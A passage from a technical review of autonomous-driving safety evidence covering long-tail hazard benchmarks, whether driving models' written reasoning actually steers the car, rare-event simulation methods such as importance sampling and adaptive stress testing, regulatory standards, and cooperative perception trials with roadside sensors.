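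In ExceptionDrive, Luo and colleagues edited hazards into real scenes and ran each planner on both the edited and original versions, so any change in the path comes from the edit. The 21 kinds of hazard range from a pedestrian stepping out to a collapsed road surface. Impromptu VLA, a vision-language-action model, changed its path the most, by 2.2 metres on average, yet still entered the hazardous area in 79% of cases. ST-P3, a 2022 planner with no language model, had the lowest rate, at 78%. Pretraining on text therefore gave no visible advantage in this test, although the planners also differ in other ways.

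Models did somewhat better at choosing an action in words. Asked to choose one of five strategies, such as stopping or yielding, a general vision-language model was right 52% of the time. This rose to 71% when it was given a second model's description of the hazard. But the second model had the benchmark's list of hazard types, and the chosen strategy was still not cautious enough in 29% of cases.

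Waymo's long-tail dataset, WOD-E2E (Runsheng Xu and colleagues, 2025), contains about 22 hours of situations that each occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving. Human raters score several possible paths for a scene, and a model does well if its path is close to one they rated highly. This is fairer than comparing it with a single recorded path, because there is often more than one safe response. Tang, You and colleagues (2026) used the dataset in *HERMES* to test a lightweight planner that receives hazard descriptions and advice from a large model in the cloud. They report better results than earlier methods, but they generated all the descriptions in advance, so their experiments don't account for delays or lost connections.

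### Whether general knowledge survives driving training

General-purpose models are weak at the geometry of driving. In the nuReasoning tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro located objects accurately enough only 2.4% of the time, compared with 46% for a much smaller model trained on the dataset. It also answered only 38% of questions about alternative actions correctly, compared with 82% for the smaller model. Some of this second gap may exist because the smaller model learned how the dataset's labels distinguish "unsafe" from "suboptimal".

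Training a model to drive can also damage the knowledge it was meant to bring to driving. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes in real scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the same family as Alpamayo's language component, got 71% right. Alpamayo 1.5 got 37%, below the 46% expected from guessing. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, so part of this drop may reflect poor instruction-following. Another driving model scored only two points below the general model it was built on, so large losses are avoidable.

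Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation (r = −0.1) between a model's path errors and its accuracy on the questions. With 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Still, a model that is good at one isn't necessarily good at the other. UniDrive-VLA, for example, predicted ordinary paths best but came seventh on the questions.

### Traffic signs and poor visibility

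Yang and colleagues also measured whether the manoeuvre agrees with the text. For example, if the text mentions an obstacle directly ahead, their rules require the model to slow down or stop, and if the text describes a clear road, the model must not brake. Training on driving examples alone raised the share of correct manoeuvres from 18% to 71% but lowered consistency from 72% to 62%. Reinforcement learning then raised consistency to 97.2%. That figure overstates the model's consistency, because the same rules were used for both the training reward and the test.

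The team then tried six outside sets of difficult scenes, with about 100 scenes in each.

| Scenes | Complex scenes sent to the fast route | Correct manoeuvre | Text and manoeuvre consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 6.7% | 80.1% | 97.2% |
| Construction zones | 16.7% | 66.8% | 89.1% |
| Night | 19.8% | 71.3% | 88.5% |
| Complex junctions | 20.5% | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Dense city traffic | 21.2% | 68.7% | 86.2% |
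| Rain or snow with low visibility | 33.8% | 59.7% | 80.9% |
| Traffic signs | 38.6% | 56.9% | 78.8% |

Average consistency fell to 85.2%. Each accuracy figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the exact order is unreliable, but the overall decline is clear.

The first column may matter most. The Arbiter skips the reasoning in many scenes that need it because signs are often small and off to the side, and bad weather hides the details that would make a scene look complex. A system that selects when to use reasoning must first recognise that a scene is unusual, which is the same problem anomaly detectors face.

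The text can also be consistent with the driving and still be false. A model that misses a stop sign, outputs a description of a clear road and drives on passes the test.

### Whether the text steers the car

Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a model's explanation can be a rationalisation after the fact, coherent but with no causal link to the planned path.

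The training data may encourage this. In nuReasoning, Gemini wrote its explanations with access to the path the car went on to take. It was told to treat that path as correct and, if the images seemed to conflict with it, to interpret the scene in a way that justified it. Yang and colleagues had their annotating model choose the manoeuvre and then write reasons for it, but reversed that order in the training data. Human reviewers corrected many of the nuReasoning labels, but both driving models still learn from justifications written for a decision already made.

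Manalu and colleagues tested the link directly by changing a model's text while keeping the images the same. The table shows how far the path moved on average, in metres. In the two text columns, the shift caused by a harmless rewording has been subtracted.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision in the text changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | <0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
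| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on whether there was any text than on its content. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the content, but deleting its text had no more effect than rewording it. A false sentence could therefore mislead the model, but the sentence it generated itself added little to what it already got from the images. Not all the test scenes were rare, and the text might contribute more where the images are harder to interpret.

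The team also compared the models' stated directions with their paths. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give. This test may be too strict, because a small move to the right on a road that bends left would probably count as a contradiction. On another dataset, AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, even though changing its text had little effect on the path. Agreement between text and path is poor evidence that one causes the other, because both can come from the same images.

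In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they tested ORION in the driving simulator CARLA. ORION's actions matched its text better overall than the Alpamayo models' did. But a text that made the car slow down had just as much effect with its words shuffled, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, travelled 20 metres less in six seconds when the researchers kept inserting text about a car ahead on an empty road. CARLA's images are unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably makes it rely more on text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effect as an upper limit. When Chembu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning in one real scene, its path did not change. The two results are compatible if the text matters mainly when the images give the model little information. Nguyen and colleagues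 also report that the text's influence depends on how conspicuous the visual evidence is.

Alpamayo-R1 responded three to five times more weakly than version 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which Manalu and colleagues say the released R1 model had not undergone. But version 1.5 also has a stronger language component and more training data, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the difference.

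### The cost of delay and invented objects

Huang and colleagues trained a version of nuVLA that writes out its reasoning before planning. It scored 70.2 and took 1.7 seconds per scene on a workstation chip. A version trained on the same kind of reasoning, but which planned the path without writing any out, scored 70.9 and took 0.2 seconds. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 23 metres in 1.7 seconds and under 3 metres in 0.2 seconds. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from training on explanations, and the model didn't need to write any while driving. A better-optimised system can be much faster, and NVIDIA has reported a delay of 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1 in a test car.

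In scenes with pedestrians, Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION's text mentioned things that weren't there 60% to 72% of the time, compared with 3% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. These errors may do little harm in ORION, because the meaning of its text hardly affects the path, but in Alpamayo 1.5 they can stop the car. On an empty suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5's text described speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, and the car failed to finish in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished every time.

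If developers make a driving model's written reasoning control the car, errors in that reasoning will become more dangerous, including any caused by misleading words on a sign.

### From test scenes to the road

The gains in nuReasoning were measured in open-loop tests, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the model does. A model that brakes late can't then correct its mistake, and other drivers don't brake when it cuts in front of them. Yang and colleagues' system outputs only a manoeuvre, not a path.

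There is less evidence from closed-loop tests. NVIDIA has reported that Alpamayo-R1 had fewer close encounters in simulation than a version trained only to output paths, which supports the developers' case. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, ORION successfully completed 55% of the routes in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. But shuffling the words of ORION's written reasoning didn't change their effect on the path, so the score can't be credited to the meaning of that reasoning.

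In *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, Kannan (2026), Motional's vice president of autonomy technology, hopes that reasoning will also make it easier to understand why a system fails. For present models, there is stronger evidence that reasoning improves driving than that the explanations can be trusted. Crash investigators who relied on a model's explanation could easily blame the wrong part of the system.

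As with the anomaly tests, these scores can't be converted into a crash rate. Most of the tests also leave out the separate safety checks that a company might add. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explores one such check, which compares the model's text with its path while the car is driving. This could catch a model that writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and keeps its speed, but if a model mistakes a road worker's stop sign for a permanent one, writes that the car may go after stopping, and then goes, the check would miss the error because the text and the path agree.

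## Simulation as a way to measure rare failures

Developers can use closed-loop simulation to measure a crash rate, which they can't calculate from scores on fixed test scenes. They run the driving software through random scenarios that occur as often as they would in real traffic, and count the crashes. Nobody gets hurt, and they can repeat the test after every software update.

### Why random simulation is wasteful

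Suppose the car crashes in one scenario in a million, so p = 10⁻⁶. After n random runs, the estimate of p is the number of crashes divided by n. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing by p gives a relative error of about

1 / √(np)

Since np is the expected number of crashes, the accuracy depends only on the number of crashes the test produces. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, and therefore 100/p = 10⁸ runs. If each run simulated 30 seconds of driving in real time, the test would take 95 years on one computer or five weeks on a thousand, and nearly all of the simulated driving would be uneventful.

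A developer who stopped after 100,000 runs would have a 90% chance of seeing no crash. The PyApprox software tutorial *Importance Sampling for Rare Events* notes that this method is unbiased even when it gives an estimate of zero, because the average over many repeated tests would be right, but that any single test is useless.

### Importance sampling

A simulator has one great advantage over a road, which is that testers can make hazards more common and then correct for having done so. Let P(x) be the natural probability of scenario x, and let F(x) be 1 if the car crashes in it and 0 otherwise. If the testers draw scenarios from another distribution, Q, the crash rate can be rewritten as

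p = Σ F(x) · P(x) = Σ F(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · Q(x)

They therefore run scenarios drawn from Q, weight each crash by w = P(x)/Q(x), and divide the weighted total by the number of runs. On average, this equals the crash probability under P, provided Q gives a nonzero probability to every scenario that can end in a crash.

Suppose the car crashes whenever a pedestrian steps out from behind a van while low sun blinds the camera. The pedestrian and the blinding sun each occur independently in one scenario in 1,000, so the crash rate is 10⁻⁶. In simulation, the testers raise both probabilities to one in ten. The crash now occurs in one run in 100, which is 10,000 times as often, so each crash gets a weight of 1/100 × 1/100, or 1/10,000, to correct for the increase. Estimating the crash rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, which now require about 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

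In theory, the best Q would contain only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every run would then have the weight p, so a single run would give the exact answer. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that nobody can do this, because it requires knowing p already.

### How bad weights spoil the estimate

The example works because every crash has the same weight. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on these methods, shows what happens otherwise. Owen estimates the chance that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. Stretching all ten tasks fourfold made overruns common, but one of the 10,000 runs then had 43% of the total weight. The effective number of runs,

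nₑ = (Σw)² / Σw²

was only 4.9. Stretching just the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better, and reduced the variance about 1,200-fold.

Driving involves far more than ten random quantities. If 20 cars each make ten decisions a second, one simulated minute contains 12,000 decisions. A run's weight is the product of one factor for each decision whose probabilities the testers have changed, so small changes to all of them would leave a few runs with nearly all the weight.

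Unknown hazards cause a different error. Suppose the car also crashes when it meets a loose tyre, again in one scenario in a million, and the testers haven't thought of tyres. The true crash rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 10,000 runs there is a 99% chance that no tyre crash appears, and the testers will report about half the true rate with a misleadingly small error bar. In the remaining 1% of cases, one tyre crash appears with a weight of about 1.2 instead of 0.0001, and the estimate is some 60 times too high. Owen recommends drawing part of the sample from the natural distribution, which limits how large a weight can get but doesn't make the tyre any more likely to appear.

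O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to a complete driving system, including its camera-based network, in simulated motorway traffic. In each round, they shifted Q towards the most dangerous scenarios found so far. Dangerous events became 2 to 20 times as frequent, which is useful but far less than 10,000 times.

Subset simulation reaches the rare event in stages instead. Testers might split a one-in-a-million crash into six stages, each closer to a collision than the last, with a one-in-ten chance of reaching each stage from the one before. Estimating the crash probability to within about 10% would take about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,000 in all, if the runs were independent. They usually aren't, because each stage starts from variations on the previous stage's most dangerous runs. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use such methods,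 and described the number of variables in a scenario as a key limitation.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose Q. The network controls the surrounding cars, which drive naturally most of the time. At selected moments, it raises the probability that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in. Few decisions differ from natural driving, so the weights stay manageable.

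Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because nearly all the training data were uneventful. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments when a crash was not a realistic possibility, which made up more than 99% of the total, and joined the rest together. The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
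|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Motorway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the first setting, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent as in natural traffic. Equal weights would have given a speed-up of about 20,000, but uneven weights reduced it by a factor of ten, even in this carefully designed system. Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in simulated natural traffic, and the crash rates agreed for each type of crash. They had no such check for the track tests, where the natural-traffic figures come from a formula.

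The real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving system Autoware, drove on a physical track among virtual cars, so collisions with them caused no damage. Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so their crash rates don't account for floods, glare or police hand signals. They describe the result as evidence about the car's behaviour in traffic and mention weather as a possible extension.

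### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the likeliest way to make a system fail. Engineers first used it on software that prevents aircraft collisions. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, state the problem as choosing a sequence of disturbances a₁, a₂, … to

maximise P(a₁) · P(a₂) · … · P(a_T), subject to the run ending in a crash

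A reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances. At every step it receives a penalty of roughly −log P(a), where P(a) is the probability of the disturbance, so less likely disturbances are penalized more. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the smallest total penalty is the most likely one. A run that ends without a crash receives a much larger penalty, which grows with the distance between the car and the pedestrian, so early attempts move closer to a collision even if they don't cause one.

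In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) searched for collisions involving a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled both the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements, so it could combine a small change in the pedestrian's movement with a small sensor error. It found collisions by exploiting a rule in the driving software that ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The researchers already knew about this flaw, so the experiment shows that the search can find a known flaw, but not that it can find unknown ones.

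The 2020 paper argues that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. The bound applies only to single paths, and only if the search has found the global optimum rather than a local one. It doesn't limit the total probability of failure, because a thousand slightly different paths with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each add up to 10⁻⁶.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a version of the method that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. This would suit faults like the one Waymo introduced in its August 2025 software release, provided the simulator included school buses that stop to let children off.

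### Finding failures and estimating their rate

A search for failures succeeds if it finds a crash whose cause engineers can fix. Estimating the crash rate also requires knowing how likely each scenario is in real driving and covering every important way a crash can happen. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that search methods tend to converge on a single failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing often repeated the same types of crash or produced crashes that no car could have avoided. They got more variety by building knowledge of driving into the search.

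The term "failure rate" can be confusing. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that its method, Foresee, had a "failure rate" 129% higher than random testing on two driving models. Here the term refers to failures found during testing, which rise when the search improves and have no fixed relation to crashes per mile. Raw counts can also mislead. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of scenarios in which only four were distinct, while another 48 differed from them only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive. It also criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that they reflect the real world.

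Searching for failures is probably the better use of a simulator early in development, when there are many faults to fix. A company deciding whether to remove the safety driver needs to know the failure rate, which it can't get from a list of crashes whose causes it has fixed.

### Reconstructed drives and generated worlds

The crosswalk experiment gave the car pedestrian positions with some noise added. To test perception, a simulator has to produce camera images and lidar points. Older simulators do this with hand-built 3D models, as video games do, while newer ones learn to do it from recordings.

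In log reconstruction, developers start from a recorded drive. A common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a huge number of small, soft-edged blobs. Software adjusts each blob's position, shape, colour and transparency until images rendered from the blobs match the recorded frames. It can then render the scene from a slightly different place, so developers can check what the car's cameras would have recorded if it had braked later or kept further left. They can also add or remove vehicles. The images are realistic because they are based on recordings of a real street, but they become less accurate when the simulated car moves too far from the recorded route, because the cameras didn't record what was there.

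World models instead generate the sensor data step by step, in response to the car's actions. Tang and colleagues mention GAIA-1 and DriveDreamer-2 as earlier examples that can create rare hazards on demand. Waymo (2026) built its model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo then trained the model to produce lidar data as well. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, and can change the time of day or the weather with a text description. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

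Waymo's examples, published in February 2026, include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. About ten weeks later, one of the company's cars drove into real floodwater. The right decision in the simulated flood is obvious, but the real car had to judge how deep the water was and whether to stop on a fast road.

The lidar data are the least certain part of such scenes. Waymo's fleet has presumably recorded few elephants, so the model must infer an elephant's lidar echo from video and from the echoes of other objects. Water is harder, because a smooth surface can reflect a pulse away from the sensor. If the model simulated the flood's echoes as those of ordinary wet asphalt, the test would be easier or harder than a real flood, and nobody could tell which without recording one.

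### Comparing simulated and real outcomes

Researchers call such differences the reality gap. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) divides the gap into actuation, perception and behaviour. It compares software simulation, two methods that mix real and virtual testing, and fully real tests on a small-scale vehicle. The division is useful because a simulator can be accurate in one respect and badly wrong in another.

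In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), the simulated car's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real car's, but its body roll was only about a tenth as large. That simulator could have badly misled engineers checking whether a swerve would tip the car over. Ordinary driving is easier to simulate than stunts, but an emergency swerve is closer to a stunt than to ordinary driving.

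In 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues compared the outcomes of simulated tests with those of real ones, using a car and a pedestrian dummy on a California test track. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. The simulation was accurate enough for choosing which cases to test on the track, but far too inaccurate to confirm a crash rate of one in a million, because about one in 15 of the cases that were safe in simulation turned out to be unsafe.

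Simulators can also produce false crashes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that repeated runs of the same test can end differently. If a software glitch caused a false crash in one run in 100,000, false crashes would outnumber the real ones in the example above by ten to one.

Even with perfect physics, a simulation would give the wrong crash rate if its simulated people drove too well or too badly. Feng and colleagues assumed their natural traffic was realistic because they built it from recordings of real driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) warns that dangerous events are so rare in such recordings that their simulated frequency may not match reality. Its method therefore adds human errors to the simulated drivers' behavior and adjusts how often they occur until each type of crash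 is about as common as in accident statistics. This should make the crash totals more accurate, but the method assumes that crashes increase in proportion to errors, and the simulation can still match the number of crashes without reproducing their causes.

Comparisons between two systems should be more reliable than absolute rates, because some of the simulator's errors affect both equally. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unfamiliar scenario with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic, so a drop in performance comes from the change alone. The paper doesn't claim that its results transfer directly to the road.

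### Hazards nobody thought of

A more basic objection is that a simulator contains only the hazards that a person or a model put into it. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) makes a similar point, that rare events in today's traffic simulators only partly reflect real conditions. Running more simulations doesn't add the missing hazards, so if a simulator has no loose tyres, even a billion simulated miles provide no information about how a car handles them.

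Waymo says its world model can create situations its fleet has never encountered, because it draws on general video. This is an advance over replaying the company's own logs, but a person or software still has to propose each situation, such as meeting an elephant. The published demonstrations tend to be spectacular. None shows a coned-off lane, a police officer's hand signal or a school bus, the subjects of four of Waymo's five recent recalls. Waymo's internal tests surely cover more.

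World models also don't supply the probability P(x) that importance sampling needs. An engineer who types "flooded street" gets a simulated flood, but not an estimate of how often cars encounter one. The company has to get that frequency from other sources, such as weather records and fleet logs. If its cars encountered deep water once in a million miles and failed in 2% of simulated floods, the estimated failure rate would be about one in 50 million miles. A tenfold error in the frequency would cause a tenfold error in this estimate.

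A company could measure how serious the objection is by checking, each time its cars met a new hazard on the road, whether the simulator had already produced anything like it. A low simulated crash rate would deserve some confidence if the simulator had done so nine times out of ten, but if it had done so only rarely, the rate would apply to little beyond the simulator.

### UL 4600 and the regulators

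UL 4600, a standard drafted under Phil Koopman's lead and first published in 2020, sets out how companies should assemble this kind of evidence. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard sets no required mileage or maximum crash rate. A company may rely on simulation, but it must justify why the simulation is accurate enough for the claim it supports. An independent assessor then reviews the case. The review depends partly on judgement, so a lenient assessor could accept a weak argument.

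Under the EU's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems, regulators similarly accept simulation results if the manufacturer shows that its tools are credible, partly by comparing their results with physical tests. United Nations guidelines combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the company and monitoring after launch, so that the safety argument doesn't depend on a single method. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after a defect has appeared.

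UL 4600 also requires companies to keep checking the assumptions in their safety case against what happens on the road. If a safety case relied on Waymo's November update for closed lanes, the incidents three days later would count as evidence against it, even though nobody was hurt and however well the software had done in simulation.

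## Trials of vehicles and roadside sensors that share what they detect

Some failures happen because something blocks the vehicle's view, which better software can't fix. At a roundabout on the University of Waterloo's campus in Canada, a lamp post and a sign hid a pedestrian from a self-driving shuttle bus. Sensors mounted 7.5 metres up on other lamp posts had a clear view and sent the pedestrian's position to the bus over a mobile network.

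In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units send each other sensor data or detections. *CoInfra* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this made every relevant road user visible to the bus at the roundabout. A pedestrian or cyclist counted as visible if at least 10 lidar points fell on them, and a vehicle if at least 30 did. When the bus was about to enter, its own lidar covered every relevant road user at least 96% of the time. Once the bus was in the roundabout, its lidar covered all the vehicles waiting to enter only 46% of the time, and adding the roadside lidars raised this to 100%. For people waiting to cross, the figure rose from 33% to 86%.

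The gain is large, but all the bus runs took place in clear weather. The calculation also treated road users as detectable if they had enough lidar points on them, but the software may still miss them. It pooled the lidar points from all the sensors, whereas the live system sends only finished detections.

### Raw data, features or finished detections

Sharing raw data preserves the most information. When Ning and colleagues pooled the roadside lidar data before running a detector, its average precision for pedestrians and cyclists on the crossings was 72%, compared with 32% when each unit ran its own detector and the system merged the results. A person typically returned only about 11 lidar points to one unit, which was often too few for that unit's detector.

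Vehicles can instead send learned features, the grids of numbers that a network computes partway through detection. These are smaller than raw data, and sharing them usually gives better results than sharing finished detections. However, *SimBEV2X* (2026) notes that accuracy drops sharply unless every participant computes its features with an identical network. Rival carmakers would have to agree on one network or translate between their different features.

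Finished detections are lists of objects with their positions and speeds. These lists are small, and any car can use them regardless of the sender's sensors or software. The current European and American message standards use this format, according to *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2026).

Early experiments suggested that cars lose little accuracy by sharing finished detections instead of raw data or intermediate features. Xu, Xiang and colleagues released the first large simulated dataset of cars sharing data, with 11,464 frames, in *OPV2V* (2021). On its standard towns, *Adaptive Feature Fusion for Cooperative Perception using LiDAR Point Clouds* (2022) reports an average precision of 67.9% for a car alone, 85.8% with shared detections and 89.1% with shared raw data. *GT-Space* (2026) used the same dataset to test mixed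 equipment. The weakest participants scored about 40% alone and 82% with shared detections, while two methods that translate features between different networks reached 83% to 84%.

Ning and colleagues measured how long each kind of message took over a commercial 5G network. The last column of the table shows how much closer a car and an object approaching each other at 20 metres a second would get in that time.

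| Message from each roadside unit | Size | Average delay | Messages lost | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished detections | 1–2 KB | 24 ms | 0% | 0.5 m |
| Cropped lidar points | 30–40 KB | 44 ms | 0% | 0.9 m |
| Two compressed images | 500–600 KB | 2,190 ms | 64% | 44 m |

The roadside computer also takes about 52 milliseconds to process its sensor data before sending anything, which adds another metre. Rain and snow hardly affected the average delay of small messages, although ice blocked some of the roadside lidars' beams.

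### What delay does to accuracy

At a closing speed of 20 metres a second, a 100-millisecond delay in a message puts an object 2 metres from its true position, which is more than the width of most cars. The receiver can correct for this if the message includes a timestamp and the object's speed, but the correction fails if the object is a pedestrian who has since stopped or turned round.

Many vehicles would share data over C-V2X (cellular vehicle-to-everything), a type of radio that can link them directly to each other and to roadside units without a mobile network. For *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) drove three cars with commercial C-V2X radios around junctions, motorway ramps and car parks, with a fourth radio at the roadside. They recorded sensor data and the capacity of the radio links, then calculated how well published methods for sharing features would work over those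 links. The table shows average precision when a car receives data from the other two cars and the roadside unit.

| Method | Data per frame | Delay | Unlimited link | C-V2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 75% | 23% |
| CoBEVT | 1.5 MB | 12 s | 75% | 50% |
| ERMVP | 1.0 MB | 5.2 s | 81% | 56% |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 73% | 61% |

CoSDH had the lowest score on an unlimited link but the highest on the real one. V2VNet's score fell from 33% with one roadside unit to 23% with all three partners, because the partners competed for the same radio channel. Ranking methods without accounting for the radio link is therefore of little use for deciding what to install.

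Even CoSDH's messages arrive about eight frames late, so the receiver can miss a moving vehicle and falsely detect one where it used to be. In *Fresh, Not Full*, Yang, Xu and Yang (2026) looked for the most useful data to send on time. In their tests on Wu and colleagues' recordings, the delay cut CoSDH's score from 70.3% to 54.4%. They then added a stream of up-to-date features, using 6% as much data as the full messages. Choosing the features that had changed most since the receiver's last update brought the score back to 66.9%. Choosing at random recovered up to 8% of the loss, and choosing the features where the sender was most confident of an object recovered less than 5%. The sender can easily be confident of a parked car, for example, but the receiver already has it in the right place.

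To send only changes, the sender needs an exact copy of what the receiver holds. Yang and colleagues keep such a copy by applying the same updates at both ends, which requires the sender to know when each message arrived. In their replay, a fixed formula set the delays. On a real road, where messages can get lost, the receiver would presumably have to send acknowledgements, which would also use network capacity.

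Some systems seem almost unaffected by delay. *CoopOcc* (2026) identified occupied space with an accuracy that stayed between 76.4% and 76.6% as the delay grew from zero to one second. The most likely explanation is that buildings and other things that don't move make up most of the occupied space. Pedestrians fill so little of it that the system could put every one of them in the wrong place and the average accuracy would hardly change.

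### Position errors and lost messages

A shared detection is only as accurate as the sender's estimate of its own position and heading. A half-degree error in a car's heading misplaces an object 100 metres away by 0.9 metres. With irregular delays averaging around 300 milliseconds, the method in *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) scored 76.1% with position errors of about 10 centimetres and 71.2% with errors of about half a metre and half a degree.

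Mohammadisarab and colleagues simulated a motorway on which half the vehicles were connected and shared processed detections. With only its own sensors, a car located about 71% of the vehicles within 50 metres to an accuracy of 5 metres, because other vehicles hid the rest. With perfect sharing, it located 98%, even at long range. Lost messages lowered this by only about 8% at 500 metres, because an average of more than three connected cars reported each vehicle.

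Satellite positioning errors of about 2 metres could also make two cars report the same vehicle in two places, so that the software counted it twice. On average, this created one non-existent vehicle in each 50-metre band of distance, which would hold about six real ones at the simulated traffic density. With very noisy sensors, there were four non-existent vehicles per band. Braking for non-existent vehicles this often would be dangerous on a motorway.

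More partners can also crowd the communication channel. *SwarmDrive* (2026) simulated a junction with blocked views, where the success rate rose from 70% for a single car to 93% for four, then fell to 87% for eight as their messages collided. *CADET* (2026) tested a car driving at 20 miles per hour towards a pedestrian who steps out from behind a lorry. The car's camera failed in poor visibility, and help from the roadside failed when the computer processing the images was overloaded.

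### Average accuracy and rare situations

Tests on real recordings confirm that sharing helps on average. DAIR-V2X, an early dataset from real junctions, pairs one vehicle with one roadside unit and contains about 39,000 lidar frames, according to *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023). Zhao, Tang and Zhang found in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026) that the roadside unit raised average precision for cars on this dataset from 68.5% to 75.6%. Published results on V2X-Real, a newer dataset with several vehicles and roadside units, show a gain of 14.6 points.

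The size of the gain depends heavily on how it is tested. Zhao and colleagues first measured a gain of only 1.6 points on the V2X-Real dataset, using a partly trained model, a shorter range and a single class for all road users. Merging the classes means that ordinary cars dominate the score, although a second viewpoint probably helps most with pedestrians and lorries.

None of these figures measures performance in rare situations, which *SEAL* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) claims to address directly. It combined camera images from a car and a roadside unit in a vision-language model that outputs a driving path. To represent the "long tail" of rare situations, it used OpenAI's GPT-4o to add heavy snow or dense fog to DAIR-V2X images. The average path error was 0.91 metres in snow and 0.98 in fog, compared with 1.08 and 1.06 for the same team's previous model, V2X-VLM.

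The collision results are much weaker evidence. In fog, SEAL had the same collision rate as V2X-VLM. The published rates fit whole numbers of collisions in a test set of 141 scenes, 13 of them in snow and about ten in fog. If those counts are right, each model collided in two foggy scenes, and one more or one fewer collision would change its rate by about ten percentage points.

SEAL also receives a label saying whether the scene is normal, snowy or foggy, which a real car would have to work out. It needs 12.4 million bits per second for the roadside images, nearly eight times the 1.6 million that Yang and colleagues derive from the C-V2X measurements. Snow and fog are only a small part of the long tail, and the test includes fallen cargo, police hand signals or coned-off lanes only if DAIR-V2X happened to record them.

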